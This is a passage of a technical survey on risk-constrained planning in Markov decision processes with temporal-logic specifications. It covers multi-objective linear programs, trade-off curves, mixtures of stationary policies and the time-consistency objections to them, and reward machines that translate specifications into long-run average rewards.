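Etessami and colleagues begin with a product of the MDP and automata for all the specifications. For every set $R$ of specifications, they find a set $T_R$ of product states from which the agent can satisfy all of $R$ with probability one. Under every policy, runs that satisfy all of $R$ must also visit $T_R$ infinitely often, except for a set of runs with probability zero. They then add one absorbing state for each $R$ and give the states in $T_R$ an action that leads there. If a state belongs to $T_R$ for several sets $R$, it needs actions only for the largest of them. The new action corresponds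 to staying. Satisfying specification $\varphi_i$ becomes reaching any absorbing state whose set $R$ contains $\varphi_i$. They prove that the same combinations of probabilities are achievable before and after this change.

The linear program for several targets uses the flow equations of the discounted program with $\gamma=1$, one for each non-target state. Its variable $y(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ before reaching a target. The probability of reaching a target $g$ is the total flow into it, $\sum_{s,a}P(g\mid s,a)\,y(s,a)$, so each threshold is one linear inequality.

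Total counts, unlike discounted counts, can be infinite. For example, a robot that waits at its charging station forever uses *wait* infinitely often. Etessami and colleagues first remove all states from which no target is reachable. They then show that it is enough to consider policies that keep some chance of reaching a target from every remaining state, and under these policies the counts are finite. Collapsing the components prevents infinite counts because the steps an agent takes inside a component no longer appear in the program.

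A stationary, possibly randomised policy on the extended product can achieve any combination of target probabilities that a policy with memory can. The combinations that stationary policies achieve form a convex set, because they are a projection of the linear program's feasible set. If a policy with memory achieved a combination outside this set, then for some non-negative weights, its weighted sum of probabilities would be higher than that of any combination in the set. But maximising such a weighted sum is an ordinary reward problem, in which the agent earns a target's weight on arriving there. This problem always has an optimal stationary policy, so no policy with memory can achieve a combination outside the set.

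The method extends to strict thresholds. To decide whether some policy satisfies $\psi$ with probability greater than 0.9, the linear program constrains the probability to be at least $0.9+\zeta$ and maximises $\zeta$. Such a policy exists if the maximum is positive. Strict thresholds are useful for verifying systems made of several parts. Suppose an engineer wants to check that a component's output satisfies $\psi$ with probability at least 0.9 whenever its input satisfies $\varphi$ with probability at least 0.95. The algorithm searches for a way to control the input so that $\varphi$ has probability at least 0.95 and $\psi$ has probability below 0.9. If there is none, the guarantee holds, and the engineer can combine it with guarantees for the other parts.

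When all thresholds are 0 or 1, graph searches can replace the linear program. For instance, an engineer may ask whether some policy satisfies one specification with certainty and another with positive probability. The algorithm removes every state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the first specification and every action that might lead to such a state. It then checks whether the remaining MDP contains a state from which the agent can satisfy both specifications together.

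The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, with its probabilities written as fractions, but doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas, because the automata can be that large. Even a single formula requires doubly exponential time in the worst case, so Etessami and colleagues handle several specifications with no worse a bound than for one.

The 2025 work adds little to what a planner can compute. Its program is more compact than the 2008 program because it has variables for components and exits instead of all state-action pairs. If a product of 100,000 states forms one end component, the collapsed program has a single flow equation, although a graph search must first go through the whole product. More importantly, the November version uses its program to describe optimal policies and translates specifications into rewards. The revision uses the collapsed MDP for learning,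 which helps because an agent can identify the components without knowing the exact probabilities.

### Trade-off curves

A designer who has not yet chosen a threshold may want to see how each choice would affect the other probabilities. The trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, contains all achievable combinations of probabilities in which no probability can be raised without lowering another. For the example with five components, the curve has three corners.

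| Policy | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Exit $b$, then go on to $C_5$ and stay | 1 | 0 |
| Exit $a$, then stay | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exit $b$, then stay in $C_4$ | 0 | 1 |

The curve is straight between neighbouring corners, so the best achievable value of the objective is $1-q/3$ for thresholds $q$ up to 0.75 and $3(1-q)$ above that. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the probability of success by about 3 percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 30. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the negative of the curve's slope, so it jumps from 1/3 to 3 at the middle corner.

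Even with two reachability objectives, a complete list of the corners can be too long to compute. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with $n$ states whose curves have $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners, which means at least $n^{k\log n}$ for some constant $k>0$ once $n$ is large.

The construction starts from a known result about shortest paths. In some road networks, where every road has two costs, such as time and money, the trade-off curve for travelling from one end to the other has this many corners. The nodes of these networks lie in layers, and every road leads from one layer to the next. In the MDP the agent chooses a road at each node. With probability 1/2 it moves on along the road. With smaller probabilities, which decrease as the road's two costs increase, it goes to a red or to a blue absorbing state, and otherwise the run ends without reaching either colour. The agent gets as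 far as layer $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$, so the construction multiplies the chances of red and blue in that layer by $2^i$ to compensate. Every road then contributes to the probability of red a fixed amount minus a multiple of its first cost, wherever it lies on the route. The total for a path is

$$\Pr(\text{red})=k_1-k_2\times(\text{total first cost}),$$

with constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that are the same for all paths, and the probability of blue depends on the second cost in the same way. Making the path cheap in both costs is therefore the same problem as making both colours likely, and the two problems have matching corners.

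*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) states that a multi-objective linear program computes the trade-off curve for absorbing targets in polynomial time. This can be true only if the linear program itself counts as the description of the curve, because the number of corners may grow faster than any polynomial. A designer with a fixed threshold does not need to list the corners, since one linear program finds the optimum directly.

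A short list of points can approximate the whole curve. An $\varepsilon$-approximate curve is a set of achievable combinations that contains, for every achievable combination, a member that comes within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of it in every probability. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a designer who chooses from the list gives up at most about 5% of any probability in relative terms. Etessami and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute such a list in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in $1/\varepsilon$. They rely on a general result on linear programs with several objectives by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000). For two objectives, an algorithm by Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2008) finds the shortest possible list in polynomial time.

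These algorithms need only a routine that maximises weighted sums of the objectives. Etessami and colleagues note that in practice this routine can be an iterative method such as value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each state's value. The polynomial guarantee then no longer applies. Although weighted sums are a poor way to state a constraint, they work well for tracing the curve, because each choice of weights yields a point on it and the designer can choose a mixture afterwards.

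The number of specifications is a more serious limit than the size of the MDP. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), which treats several long-run averages, gives an approximation algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the MDP and in $1/\varepsilon$ but exponential in the number of objectives. The 2008 method has a similar problem, since $k$ specifications have $2^k$ subsets and each may need its own absorbing state. With one objective and one constraint, the collapsed MDP has only four outcomes, but ten specifications could require 1,024 absorbing states.

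The same approach works for requirements on the average reward of individual runs. To maximise the probability that a run's long-run averages all reach given levels, Brázdil and colleagues first find the maximal end components in which the agent can reach those levels, and then maximise the probability of getting to one of them. The levels affect the result only by determining which components qualify. Since there are finitely many components, the best achievable probability falls only in jumps as the required levels rise.

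## What an optimal policy looks like under a risk threshold

Without constraints, a deterministic stationary policy on the product MDP is always enough to maximize the probability of success, but under a risk threshold it often isn't. In the reach-avoid problem with two actions, for instance, the optimal policy randomizes, taking the riskier action with probability 1/4. In other problems the agent also has to remember the outcome of its random choice.

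### Five kinds of problem

In the August 2026 revision, Wagner and colleagues consider five kinds of problem, all with one objective and one constraint, and compare which policies are sufficient for an optimum in each kind.

| Problem | One randomised stationary policy | Mixture of two deterministic stationary policies | Mixture of two randomised stationary policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward | enough | enough | enough |
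| Reaching absorbing targets | enough | enough | enough |
| Limit-average reward | enough if the MDP is unichain | enough | enough |
| Reaching a target and avoiding a hazard | not enough | enough | enough |
| Recurrence | not enough | enough with one added bit of memory | enough |

A single deterministic stationary policy is not enough for any of the five, because a threshold can fall between the values that such policies achieve.

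For discounted reward, a randomised stationary policy can match the visit frequencies of any other policy, so more complicated policies cannot do better. A mixture of at most two deterministic policies can also be optimal. Without the risk constraint, each vertex of the linear program's feasible set corresponds to a deterministic policy, and adding the constraint creates new vertices only on edges between two of these.

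The same reasoning applies to absorbing targets if we replace discounted visits with expected visits before absorption. An agent that lingers forever in other states reaches no target, so the designer loses nothing by ruling this out.

Under limit-average reward, stationary policies may not be enough on a multichain MDP. If a one-way door connects two rooms, no stationary policy can spend half of its expected time in each, but a mixture that chooses "stay" or "go through" with equal probability at the start can. Mixtures of deterministic stationary policies are enough in general, because any weighted sum of long-run averages has a deterministic stationary policy that maximises it. Every corner of the set of achievable averages therefore comes from such a policy, and the constrained optimum lies at a corner or on the edge between two neighbouring corners.

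When the agent must avoid a hazard, lingering forever becomes valuable because it is safe. Recurrence constraints include this case and add the difficulty that the agent may have to keep returning to several places.

### Waiting forever, but only in some runs

The revision's first example shows why stationary policies fail when waiting is safe. The agent starts in $s_0$, where it can wait indefinitely. If it leaves, it lands on the target or on a hazard, each with probability 1/2, and remains there. The objective is to reach the target, and the constraint is to avoid the hazard with probability at least $q=0.9$.

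If the agent eventually leaves with probability $x$, it reaches the target with probability $x/2$ and avoids the hazard with probability $1-x/2$. The constraint limits $x to at most 0.2, so the optimal policy leaves with probability 0.2 and reaches the target with probability 0.1.

A stationary policy leaves with a fixed probability $\ell$ at every step. If $\ell>0$, the agent eventually leaves with probability one, and the policy's safety is 0.5. Only the policy with $\ell=0$ meets the threshold, but under it the agent always waits and never succeeds.

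A mixture policy solves the problem by drawing "leave at once" with probability 0.2 and "always wait" with probability 0.8. An agent with memory could instead leave with probability 0.2 at the first step and never afterwards. In both cases, the agent must remember at later steps that it has already chosen.

The November 2025 version has an example of the same point without randomness in the environment. The agent can keep taking action $a$, which satisfies the objective of visiting a marked state infinitely often, or switch to $b$, which ends these visits. The constraint is that the objective must fail with probability at least 0.9. Under every stationary policy, the objective is satisfied with probability either 0 or 1. Choosing at the start between "always $a$" with probability 0.1 and "always $b$" with probability 0.9 meets the constraint and gives the optimal success probability of 0.1.

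### Why a discounted version misleads

An engineer might try to avoid mixtures by discounting the problem, since stationary policies are then sufficient. Suppose the agent in the waiting example earns a reward for each step on the target and pays a cost for each step on the hazard. Step $t$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the weights sum to one. If the agent leaves with probability $\ell$ per step, the total weight of the steps after it leaves is $\gamma\ell/(1-\gamma+\gamma\ell)$, and half of this falls on the hazard. A discounted limit of 0.1 on the hazard then gives

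$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma\ell}{1-\gamma+\gamma\ell}=0.1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ell=\frac{1-\gamma}{4\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, the agent leaves with a probability of about 0.0025 per step. Its discounted success is 0.1 and its discounted safety is 0.9, which exactly match the true optimum. But it leaves within 100 steps in 22% of runs and within 1,000 steps in 92%, and its true safety is 0.5.

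Raising the discount factor doesn't improve true safety, which is 0.5 for every $\gamma<1$. With $\gamma=0.999$ the agent waits about ten times as long on average, but it still eventually leaves with probability one. In the limit $\gamma\to 1$, $\ell$ becomes zero, and the agent waits forever and never succeeds.

The discounted problem also has a good solution: leave immediately in a fraction $0.2/\gamma$ of runs and wait forever in the rest. For $\gamma=0.99$ this fraction is 20.2%, and true safety is 0.899. This mixture has the same discounted occupation measure as the stationary policy, so the two have equal values for every discounted reward or cost. An algorithm that searches only stationary policies finds the bad stationary policy instead of the mixture.

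Without constraints, this problem does not arise. Wagner and colleagues note in the November version that an optimal policy for a suitable discounted problem is also optimal for a single ω-regular specification once the discount factor is large enough. They conclude that with constraints, the stationary solutions to a sequence of discounted problems need not approach an optimal policy.

### Returning to two places

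In the revision's second example, the agent stands at a junction between a left and a right room, and each room leads back to the junction. The objective is to visit the left room infinitely often, and the constraint is to visit the right room infinitely often with probability at least $q$.

A deterministic stationary policy always turns the same way at the junction, so it satisfies only one of the two specifications. A mixture of such policies can go right forever with probability $q$ and left forever with probability $1-q$, which gives a success probability of $1-q$. But the agent can satisfy both specifications with certainty by alternating between the rooms.

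Alternating takes one bit of memory, to record which room the agent visited last. An agent without memory can instead choose a room at random each time it reaches the junction. The rooms need not be equally likely, because even a room chosen with probability 0.01 each time is visited infinitely often with probability one.

The revision adds the bit to the MDP itself. Let $F$ be the objective's set of states and $F'$ the constraint's. The bit becomes 0 when the agent enters $F$, becomes 1 when it enters a state in $F'$ but not in $F$, and otherwise stays the same. The agent can then head for $F'$ when the bit is 0 and for $F$ when it is 1, and this rule is stationary and deterministic on the enlarged MDP.

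### Two policies are enough

Wagner and colleagues prove in the revision that no recurrence problem requires a more complicated policy than those in these two examples. Whenever some policy meets the threshold, an optimal policy can be built by drawing one of two randomised stationary policies at the start. On the MDP with the added bit, the two stationary policies can be deterministic.

The proof starts from an arbitrary policy, which may have unlimited memory. Its expected exit counts and settling probabilities satisfy the flow equations of the collapsed MDP. The recovery formula turns these numbers into a randomised stationary policy on the collapsed MDP that does at least as well on both specifications. The new policy may do better, because the original policy can settle in a component that contains states from $F$ without visiting them infinitely often.

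This randomised policy can be replaced with a mixture of two deterministic policies. Expected counts on the collapsed MDP are finite, so the vertices of the feasible set again correspond to deterministic policies, and the constraint adds new vertices only on the edges between them. In each component, each of the two policies either uses one particular exit or stays.

The last step translates both policies back to the original MDP. To use an exit, the agent chooses at random among the component's permitted actions until it reaches the exit's state, then takes the exit's action. To stay, it keeps choosing at random among the permitted actions forever, so it visits every state in the component infinitely often. In the deterministic version, the agent follows a shortest path to the exit, or to the set that the bit indicates. A random transition may take it off the path, but it stays inside the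 component and tries again, so it arrives with probability one.

On the collapsed MDP, the robot with the unreliable lift can choose to stay on the ground floor with probability 0.6 each time it decides. A stationary policy on the original MDP cannot do this, because the robot passes the hall repeatedly and would make a new draw each time. The mixture instead draws once, choosing "never try the lift" with probability 0.75 and "keep trying until it moves or gets stuck" with probability 0.25. A robot that keeps trying reaches the upper floor with probability 0.6 and gets stuck with probability 0.4. Overall, the robot therefore reaches the upper floor with probability 0.15 and gets stuck with probability 0.1, as the linear program requires. Once upstairs, it has to return to both the workshop and the dock, so it either randomises or uses the bit.

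The November version states the same result for ω-regular specifications, with two randomised stationary policies on the product MDP. Its proof wrongly assumes that the component graph has no cycles, but the result still holds because the revision's counting argument can replace that step.

With $K$ constraints, the bound of $K+1$ policies for total costs also applies here. Piunovskiy and Zhang credit Feinberg and Rothblum with proving it for MDPs whose expected time to absorption is finite under every policy. The collapsed MDP meets this condition.

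Mixtures also work for objectives beyond automata and recurrence. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) covers very general payoffs of infinite runs. If every policy has a finite expected payoff, a mixture of finitely many policies that never randomise can exactly match any achievable combination of expected payoffs. This includes satisfaction probabilities, since each is the expectation of a payoff that is 1 or 0. Unlike the two policies in the revision's theorem, the policies in such a mixture may need memory.

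### Thresholds that leave no room for mixing

When a constraint has to hold with probability one, the agent does not need to pick a policy at random at the start. A mixture of policies satisfies such a constraint only if every policy in it does, and one of these policies has at least the mixture's probability of success, so the agent can follow that one. The November version proves that for $q=1$ some randomised stationary policy on the product is optimal, and so is some deterministic policy with one bit of memory.

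This argument works whenever $q$ equals the highest achievable probability of satisfying the constraint. An average can equal the maximum only if every policy in the mixture achieves it, so the agent can follow the best of them. For example, if unavoidable accidents limit the probability of staying safe to 0.97, a threshold of 0.97 requires no mixing, but a threshold of 0.96 may.

### Specifications that a run settles in finite time

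Xuan and Wang study constrained problems in which both specifications are like "reach the target", which waiting forever cannot satisfy, though it can satisfy "never enter the hazard". They use co-safe LTL, the part of LTL in which every satisfying run has a finite beginning that already proves the formula true. Examples are "visit $A$ and later $B$" and, when a finite part of the run is enough to settle it, "if the run visits $C$, it visits $D$ afterwards".

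In the example, a run starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 1/2 each. The objective is to reach an absorbing goal $g$, and the constraint is to visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9.

| State | Action $u$ | Action $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | to $g$ | to checkpoint $k_1$ with probability 0.1; otherwise back to $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | to $g$ | to checkpoint $k_2$, which is absorbing |

The agent always returns to $s_1$ from $k_1$. The optimal policy takes $v$ in $s_1$ until it has visited $k_1$ and then takes $u$, which satisfies both specifications with certainty. In $s_2$ it can satisfy only one of them, and it takes $u$ with probability 0.2. The probability of success is therefore $0.5+0.5\times 0.2=0.6$, and the constraint holds with probability $0.5+0.5\times 0.8=0.9$. A deterministic policy has to take $v$ in $s_2$, so it succeeds with probability at most 0.5.

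Xuan and Wang point out that no policy that depends only on the current state and the time can match this, because the agent must not take $u$ in $s_1$ before it has seen the checkpoint. But the loss can be very small. A stationary policy that takes $u$ in $s_1$ with probability 0.001 visits $k_1$ first in 99% of the runs that start there, and with a suitable choice in $s_2$ it succeeds with probability 0.595. In the waiting example, by contrast, stationary policies have a success probability of zero.

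On the product with the automata for both specifications, the current state shows which of them the run has already satisfied. Xuan and Wang prove that a stationary policy with three modes is optimal there:

- before the run has satisfied either specification, the agent follows a policy that may randomise;
- once it has satisfied the objective, the agent maximises the probability of the constraint;
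- once it has satisfied the constraint, the agent maximises the probability of the objective.

The proof improves an arbitrary policy in two steps. After the first success, only one specification is still open, so maximising its probability cannot reduce the probability of satisfying the other. Before the first success, a stationary policy can match the expected visits of any policy that does not linger forever. Lingering forever satisfies neither specification, so an agent that would do so can head for a target instead.

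Their linear program covers only the phase before the first success. Let $Z$ be the set of product states in which the run has satisfied at least one specification. For $j\in Z$, let $V_\varphi(j)$ and $V_\psi(j)$ be the highest probabilities of satisfying each specification by continuing from $j$, with the value 1 for one that the run has already satisfied. If no run starts in $Z$, the program is

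$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{y\ge 0}\quad &\sum_{s,a}y(s,a)\sum_{j\in Z}P(j\mid s,a)\,V_\varphi(j)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{s,a}y(s,a)\sum_{j\in Z}P(j\mid s,a)\,V_\psi(j)\ \ge\ q,\\
&\sum_a y(s,a)=\beta(s)+\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,y(s',a')\quad\text{for every remaining state } s,
\end{aligned}$$

where the remaining states are those outside $Z$ from which the agent can still reach $Z$. Ordinary single-objective planning supplies the values $V_\varphi$ and $V_\psi$ beforehand.

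In the example, the flow equations are $y(s_1,u)+0.1\,y(s_1,v)=0.5$ and $y(s_2,u)+y(s_2,v)=0.5$. The objective is $0.5+y(s_2,u)$, because every run that starts in $s_1$ can end at $g$. The constraint is $0.1\,y(s_1,v)+y(s_2,v)\ge 0.9$. Its first term is at most 0.5, reached when $y(s_1,v)=5$, so $y(s_2,v)$ must be at least 0.4. Then $y(s_2,u)$ is at most 0.1, and the optimum is again 0.6.

Xuan and Wang test the method on a four-by-five grid. The agent has to visit $A$ and then $B$, and the constraint is to visit $C$. Narrow corridors lead to $B$ and to $C$. In a corridor, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways into a barrier, where it remains forever.

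A policy that meets the constraint exists for thresholds up to 0.64. Below about 0.21, the constraint has no effect, and the agent follows the policy that is best for the objective alone. These limits fit a count of slippery moves. Reaching $C$ directly takes two such moves, and $0.8^2=0.64$. Going to $B$ first, coming back and then going to $C$ takes seven, and $0.8^7\approx 0.21$.

For thresholds between these limits, the policy randomises only in cell $A$, where the agent chooses which corridor to enter first. As the threshold rises, the probabilities at $A$ change while the actions in all other cells stay the same, as expected for a linear program with a single constraint. Solving the program takes about 0.002 seconds per threshold. However, with automata of three and two states, the product has only 120 states, so the experiment is better evidence for the form of the policy than for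 scalability.

The planning result overlaps with a 2008 result by Etessami and colleagues that randomised stationary policies suffice for several absorbing targets. Xuan and Wang add the explicit three-mode form and a linear program without variables for the phase after the first success. They note that this form does not carry over directly to general LTL, where satisfaction can depend on what the agent does forever.

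### The objection to an initial draw

The November version calls the initial draw a "philosophical peculiarity" because the agent may commit for the whole run to the less safe of two policies. In the example with five components and a threshold of 0.9, the agent draws the riskier policy with probability 0.4. This policy meets the constraint only 75% of the time, but the other always meets it, so the average is 90%.

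The riskier policy can be much worse than this. If the agent draws it with probability $w$ and the other policy always meets the constraint, the riskier policy can fail with probability up to $(1-q)/w$. This bound is $0.1/0.4=0.25$ in the five-component example and $0.1/0.2=0.5$ in the waiting example. With $w=0.1$, the riskier policy can fail every time, as "always $a$" does in the November version's example without randomness, so an operator who sees that policy drawn knows that the run will violate the constraint.

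A defender of mixtures can reply that the threshold limits only the share of bad runs, and that before the draw every run faces the same 10% risk. Refusing to randomise can also reduce the chance of success. In both the waiting example and the five-component example, that chance is zero for every deterministic stationary policy that meets the threshold.

Another reply is that the timing of the draw makes little difference. In the five-component example, the agent could toss its coin when it leaves the first component instead of at the start, and a run that takes the riskier exit would face the same danger. Runs can also be treated unequally without a coin. In Xuan and Wang's example, the environment chooses the starting state, and the constraint holds with probability 1 from $s_1$ but only 0.8 from $s_2$. I think this reply answers the claim that mixtures are uniquely objectionable, but it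 also extends the objection to every constraint on an average over runs.

Haviv (1996) raised this wider objection in *On constrained Markov decision processes*. In Haviv's example, half of the runs enter a region where the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other half reach a state $y$, where the agent chooses between two regions. In one, it earns \$10 per step and spends 5% of its time in bad states. In the other, it earns \$20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

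From the start, choosing the \$10 region at $y$ gives a total risk of $0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.05=0.125$, which is just acceptable, while choosing the \$20 region gives 0.15, which is too high. So the agent has to choose the \$10 region at $y$. But an agent that started at $y$ could choose the \$20 region, since its 10% risk is within the limit. The agent that arrives at $y$ earns half as much because of the risk in a region it can no longer enter.

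*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* first defends the constrained optimum by arguing that the slack has been used up, which leaves a limit of 5% at $y$ that only the \$10 region meets. The paper then gives an example in which this argument looks much less reasonable. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%, and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1/11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because winning is so rare that going broke afterwards hardly affects the average.

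A rarely drawn policy in a mixture can be reckless for the same reason. Such behaviour violates a principle of Shapiro's, cited in the paper, that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. Once the agent has drawn the riskier policy, it knows it will not follow the safer policy that justified the draw.

### Constraints that still hold after the draw

Haviv's own remedy is a sample-path constraint, which requires almost every run to respect the limit. Ross and Varadarajan had already compared this requirement with a limit on the expected average in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). The two are equivalent for some classes of MDPs but lead to different policies in many others. Their sequel, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), proves that if any policy meets such a constraint, some stationary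 policy comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable reward. The agent can therefore get close to the optimum without an initial draw.

However, Haviv's example has no feasible policy under a sample-path constraint, because half of the runs enter the poor region whatever the agent does. Such a constraint is even more restrictive for temporal specifications. Each run either satisfies a specification or violates it, so constraining almost every run is the same as setting the threshold to $q=1$.

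A less drastic remedy is to impose the threshold separately at each point where the agent decides. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* proposes to constrain only what later decisions can influence. In Haviv's example, this means a limit on each of the two regions the agent can choose between at $y$, but none on the poor region. The agent then picks the \$20 region whether it starts at $y$ or arrives there. But the overall share of time in bad states rises to 15%, so the designer gives up the original guarantee.

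If the threshold also had to hold after a policy is drawn from the mixture, it would rule out the riskier policy in both the waiting example and the five-component example, leaving the agent with policies that never succeed. A designer could keep 0.9 for the average and choose a lower threshold, such as 0.7, for after the draw. This would allow the mixture in the five-component example, where the riskier policy achieves 0.75, but not the one in the waiting example, where the riskier policy achieves 0.5.

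Other work changes the formulation so that a plan remains optimal throughout a run, a property called time consistency. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a "risk-to-go" for this and uses it to resolve Haviv's example. Whether a plan counts as time-consistent also depends on what information its decisions may use, as *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) emphasises. A mixture of policies looks inconsistent if later decisions may depend only on the environment's state, since two runs in the same state can require different actions. If the state also records which policy was drawn, each run follows an ordinary stationary policy. This makes the plan easier to carry out but does not make the riskier policy safer.

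Replacing the threshold with another measure of risk may not avoid the difficulty. Investors who weigh the mean of their final wealth against its variance face it even without an explicit constraint. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) restores consistency by rewriting the investment problem as a model with deterministic transitions, in which the investor can again plan one step at a time.

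An operator who accepts a mixture has to make sure the agent keeps its draw for the whole run. If the agent in the waiting example restarts and draws again, each new draw gives it another 20% chance of leaving. After ten draws, it is still waiting in only 11% of runs, and its probability of avoiding the hazard has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.55.

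## Translating specifications into long-run average rewards

Most learning algorithms maximise rewards. To use one for a temporal specification, a designer can translate the specification into rewards. This works only if the policies that maximise the rewards also maximise the probability of satisfying the specification.

### What a translation has to preserve

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable function with a restricted input. It receives the states, the actions, the initial state, the labels and the specification $\varphi$, but not the transition probabilities $P$. It returns a new objective $\varphi'$, such as a reward function. For every possible $P$, the result must satisfy

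$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}_P,\varphi')\ \subseteq\ \Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}_P,\varphi),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_P$ is the MDP with transition probabilities $P$ and $\Pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the set of optimal policies. The inclusion goes only one way, so a policy can be optimal for the specification and still earn a poor reward.

The translation must not depend on $P$ because a learning agent does not know $P$. If the designer knew $P$, the definition would be too easy to meet, because the designer could compute an optimal policy and reward the agent for following it, which would leave nothing to learn.

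Many published translations miss this requirement because they contain a parameter whose correct value depends on $P$. Hahn and colleagues, for example, add an absorbing goal to the product MDP. Each time the automaton accepts, the run moves to the goal with a small probability $1-\lambda$, and the agent maximises the probability of reaching the goal. A run that accepts infinitely often reaches it with probability one. But with $\lambda=0.99$, a run that accepts only fifty times also reaches it with probability $1-0.99^{50}$, about 0.4. Such runs no longer affect which policy is optimal once $\lambda$ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues note that users simply pick a large value and hope it is large enough.

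### Why discounted rewards cannot work

Even the specification "eventually reach the target" has no optimality-preserving translation into discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues prove this with a four-state example. At the start, the agent chooses between a shortcut and a waiting room. The shortcut leads to the target with probability $p$ and otherwise to a dead end. In the waiting room, the agent moves to the target with probability $\ell$ at each step and otherwise stays.

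If the shortcut always works and the waiting room has no exit, so $p=1$ and $\ell=0$, a correct translation must give the shortcut a strictly higher value. If $p$ is instead slightly below 1 and $\ell$ slightly above 0, most runs look the same as before for a long time, and later steps are discounted almost to zero. The discounted values therefore hardly change, and the shortcut still has the higher value. But the waiting room now leads to the target with certainty and the shortcut does not, so the translation favours the wrong policy.

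With a reward of 1 for reaching the target, $\gamma=0.99$, $p=0.95$ and $\ell=0.001$, the shortcut is worth 0.95 and the waiting room about 0.09. A large enough $\gamma$ corrects this ranking, but a small enough $\ell$ then makes it wrong again.

Memory does not help. The proof covers rewards that depend on the entire history, and a small change adapts it to safety specifications.

A reduction can change the MDP as well as the objective. Alur and colleagues call a reduction sampling-based if the agent can simulate the new MDP without knowing $P$, as it can with the product of the MDP and an automaton. A reduction is robust if policies close enough to optimal for the new objective are also close to optimal for the specification. They prove that no sampling-based reduction from safety to discounted reward is robust if each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the old one. A tiny change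 in $P$ has little effect on discounted values but can lower the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0, and a robust reduction would have to reconcile the two. Limit-average rewards can also change abruptly after a tiny change in $P$, so this argument does not exclude them.

### Why averages need memory

Limit-average rewards are not discounted over time, but events that happen only finitely often do not affect the average. Le and colleagues illustrate this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Away from the station, the car can wait or drive to the station, and from the station it must drive back. All transitions are deterministic.

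A run that satisfies the specification visits the station once and then waits forever. Its limit average is the reward for waiting, because the few other steps do not affect the average. A car that always waits and never visits the station has the same limit average. So if the rewards depend only on the current transition, any reward function that makes the correct policies optimal also makes "always wait" optimal. This holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

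The specification in this example depends on a single event, but Le and colleagues prove a similar result for a recurrence objective, which no finite stretch of a run can affect. Suppose one action leads with probability $p$ to a place where the agent satisfies the objective at every step, and otherwise to failure. The other action keeps the agent at the start but occasionally sends it on a short trip that counts as a visit. If $p=1$ and the trips never happen, the rewards must favour the first action. If $p$ is slightly below 1 and trips are rare but possible, the second action satisfies the objective with certainty, yet the same rewards give it a lower average. A memoryless reward function can therefore be right for some transition probabilities, but not for all.

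A reward machine is a finite automaton that supplies the missing memory. It has an initial state $u_0$ and two functions. When the machine is in state $u$ and the agent makes the transition $(s,a,s')$, the update function $\delta_u(u,(s,a,s'))$ gives the machine's next state, and the reward function $\delta_r(u,(s,a,s'))$ gives the agent's reward. An agent can maximise these rewards with an ordinary algorithm by adding the machine's current state to its own, as in the product with an automaton.

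A two-state machine is enough to encode "eventually reach the target". It gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent first reaches the target and 1 per step from then on. The limit average of a run is therefore 1 if the run reaches the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the specification. For "never enter the trap", the machine instead gives 1 per step until the agent first enters the trap and 0 per step from then on.

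These two machines read only labels, so the same machine works in every environment. Alur and colleagues show that no finite machine of this kind works in every MDP for "visit $c$ infinitely often". Such a machine would have to give a higher average reward to a run that is always at $c$ than to one that never is. However, a run that keeps returning to $c$, but extremely rarely, gets almost the same average as one that stays away. An agent that can choose between rare visits with certainty and constant visits with probability slightly below 1 will then choose the constant visits, even though the rare visits are more likely to satisfy the specification. This result left open whether a machine built for the particular states and actions of an environment could succeed.

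### A reward machine for known transitions

Le and colleagues show that every ω-regular specification can be translated into a long-run average reward. They first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. This is enough to find the end components of the product MDP, including the accepting ones, in which the agent can satisfy the specification forever.

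Giving a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component does not guarantee that the objective is satisfied. Suppose a robot must visit a workshop infinitely often, and the only other state is a dock. In either state, it can stay or move to the other. The two states form an accepting end component, so a robot that stays at the dock forever would receive the full reward without satisfying the objective.

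The machine therefore gives rewards only for simple end components, which permit exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability one, so if the component is accepting, the run satisfies the specification. Every accepting end component contains a simple accepting one, which the designer can find by removing extra actions while keeping a path to an accepting state.

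The construction has three steps:

- List enough accepting simple end components to cover every product state that belongs to one.
- For each covered state, prescribe the action of the first component on the list that contains it.
- Pay 1 for each step in a covered state, but stop paying for good once the agent has taken any other action in a covered state.

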